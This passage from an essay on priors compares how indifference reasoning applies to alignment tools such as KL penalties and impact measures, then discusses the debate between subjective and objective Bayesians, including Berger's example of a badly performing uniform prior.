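| KL penalty | Give a uniform distribution over strings, but we know that most strings are gibberish | Do not apply: a reply is not an unknown quantity that data could reveal | Gives an average of trusted policies, once someone lists them | Acceptable conduct, or the replies used to fit the reward |
| Impact measure | Cannot choose a baseline, because the candidates differ in known ways; can give equal weights to a list of goals | Do not apply: a baseline is not an unknown quantity that data could reveal | Does not apply: a baseline makes no predictions to score | The world without the agent, or conduct that people expect |
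| Simplicity prior | Fail: no distribution treats all encodings alike | Do not apply: these rules need a quantity that varies smoothly | Gives fair coin tosses, which never learn | An agreed machine |
| Optimization in bits | Give equal chances to all outcomes on a list, but the list is a choice | Can turn trials without the optimizer into an estimate; a uniform prior would change the score by up to about 1 bit | Also gives an estimate from trials, about 0.4 bits from that of Jeffreys after 100 trials without a success | A controlled experiment |

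Weighting all goals on a list equally has the same weakness as the symmetry argument about power, which counts all relabelings of the states equally. Both depend on the list and ignore what we know about which goals are likely.

### Whether any prior is privileged

Subjective Bayesians hold that a probability expresses someone's degree of belief. These degrees must be consistent with one another, and Bayes' rule determines how they change with evidence, but no starting point is uniquely correct. Jaynes attributes to the statistician Leonard Savage the view that two people with the same information can have different priors without either being unreasonable. On this view, a symmetry argument persuades only those who already consider the cases alike.

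Jaynes replies that consistency should also apply between people, so that anyone with the same information assigns the same probabilities. Otherwise, the analysis describes the analyst's psychology. Jaynes also responds to the objection that priors are less objective than the rest of statistics, arguing that hardly anyone verifies the other probabilities in an analysis by experiment either. The demand for agreement is reasonable, but it doesn't determine which prior people should agree on, since everyone could satisfy it by adopting the same bad one.

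A stronger reply from objective Bayesians is that some priors perform worse in repeated use. Berger and colleagues discuss an example in which θ is a positive whole number and we observe one of three numbers with equal probability: half of θ (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1. Suppose we observe 20. Then θ must be 10, 40 or 41, and a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/3. It therefore gives a probability of 2/3 to the claim that θ is twice the observed number or one more (here, 40 or 41). But whatever θ is, this claim is true only when we observe the half, which happens a third of the time. A prior proportional to 1/θ gives the claim a probability of about 1/3, which matches how often it is true.

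A subjective Bayesian can accept this example as a good reason to change their prior. The example is also a limited argument for objective priors, because the test takes the probabilities of the three observations as given. Berger and colleagues describe objective inference as depending only on the data and the assumed model, so people who assume different models can still disagree. For one-off questions, such as what goals the first superintelligent system will have, nobody can check how well a prior performs over repeated cases. A range of answers from several defensible priors, as in robust Bayesian analysis, is then easier to justify than a single number.
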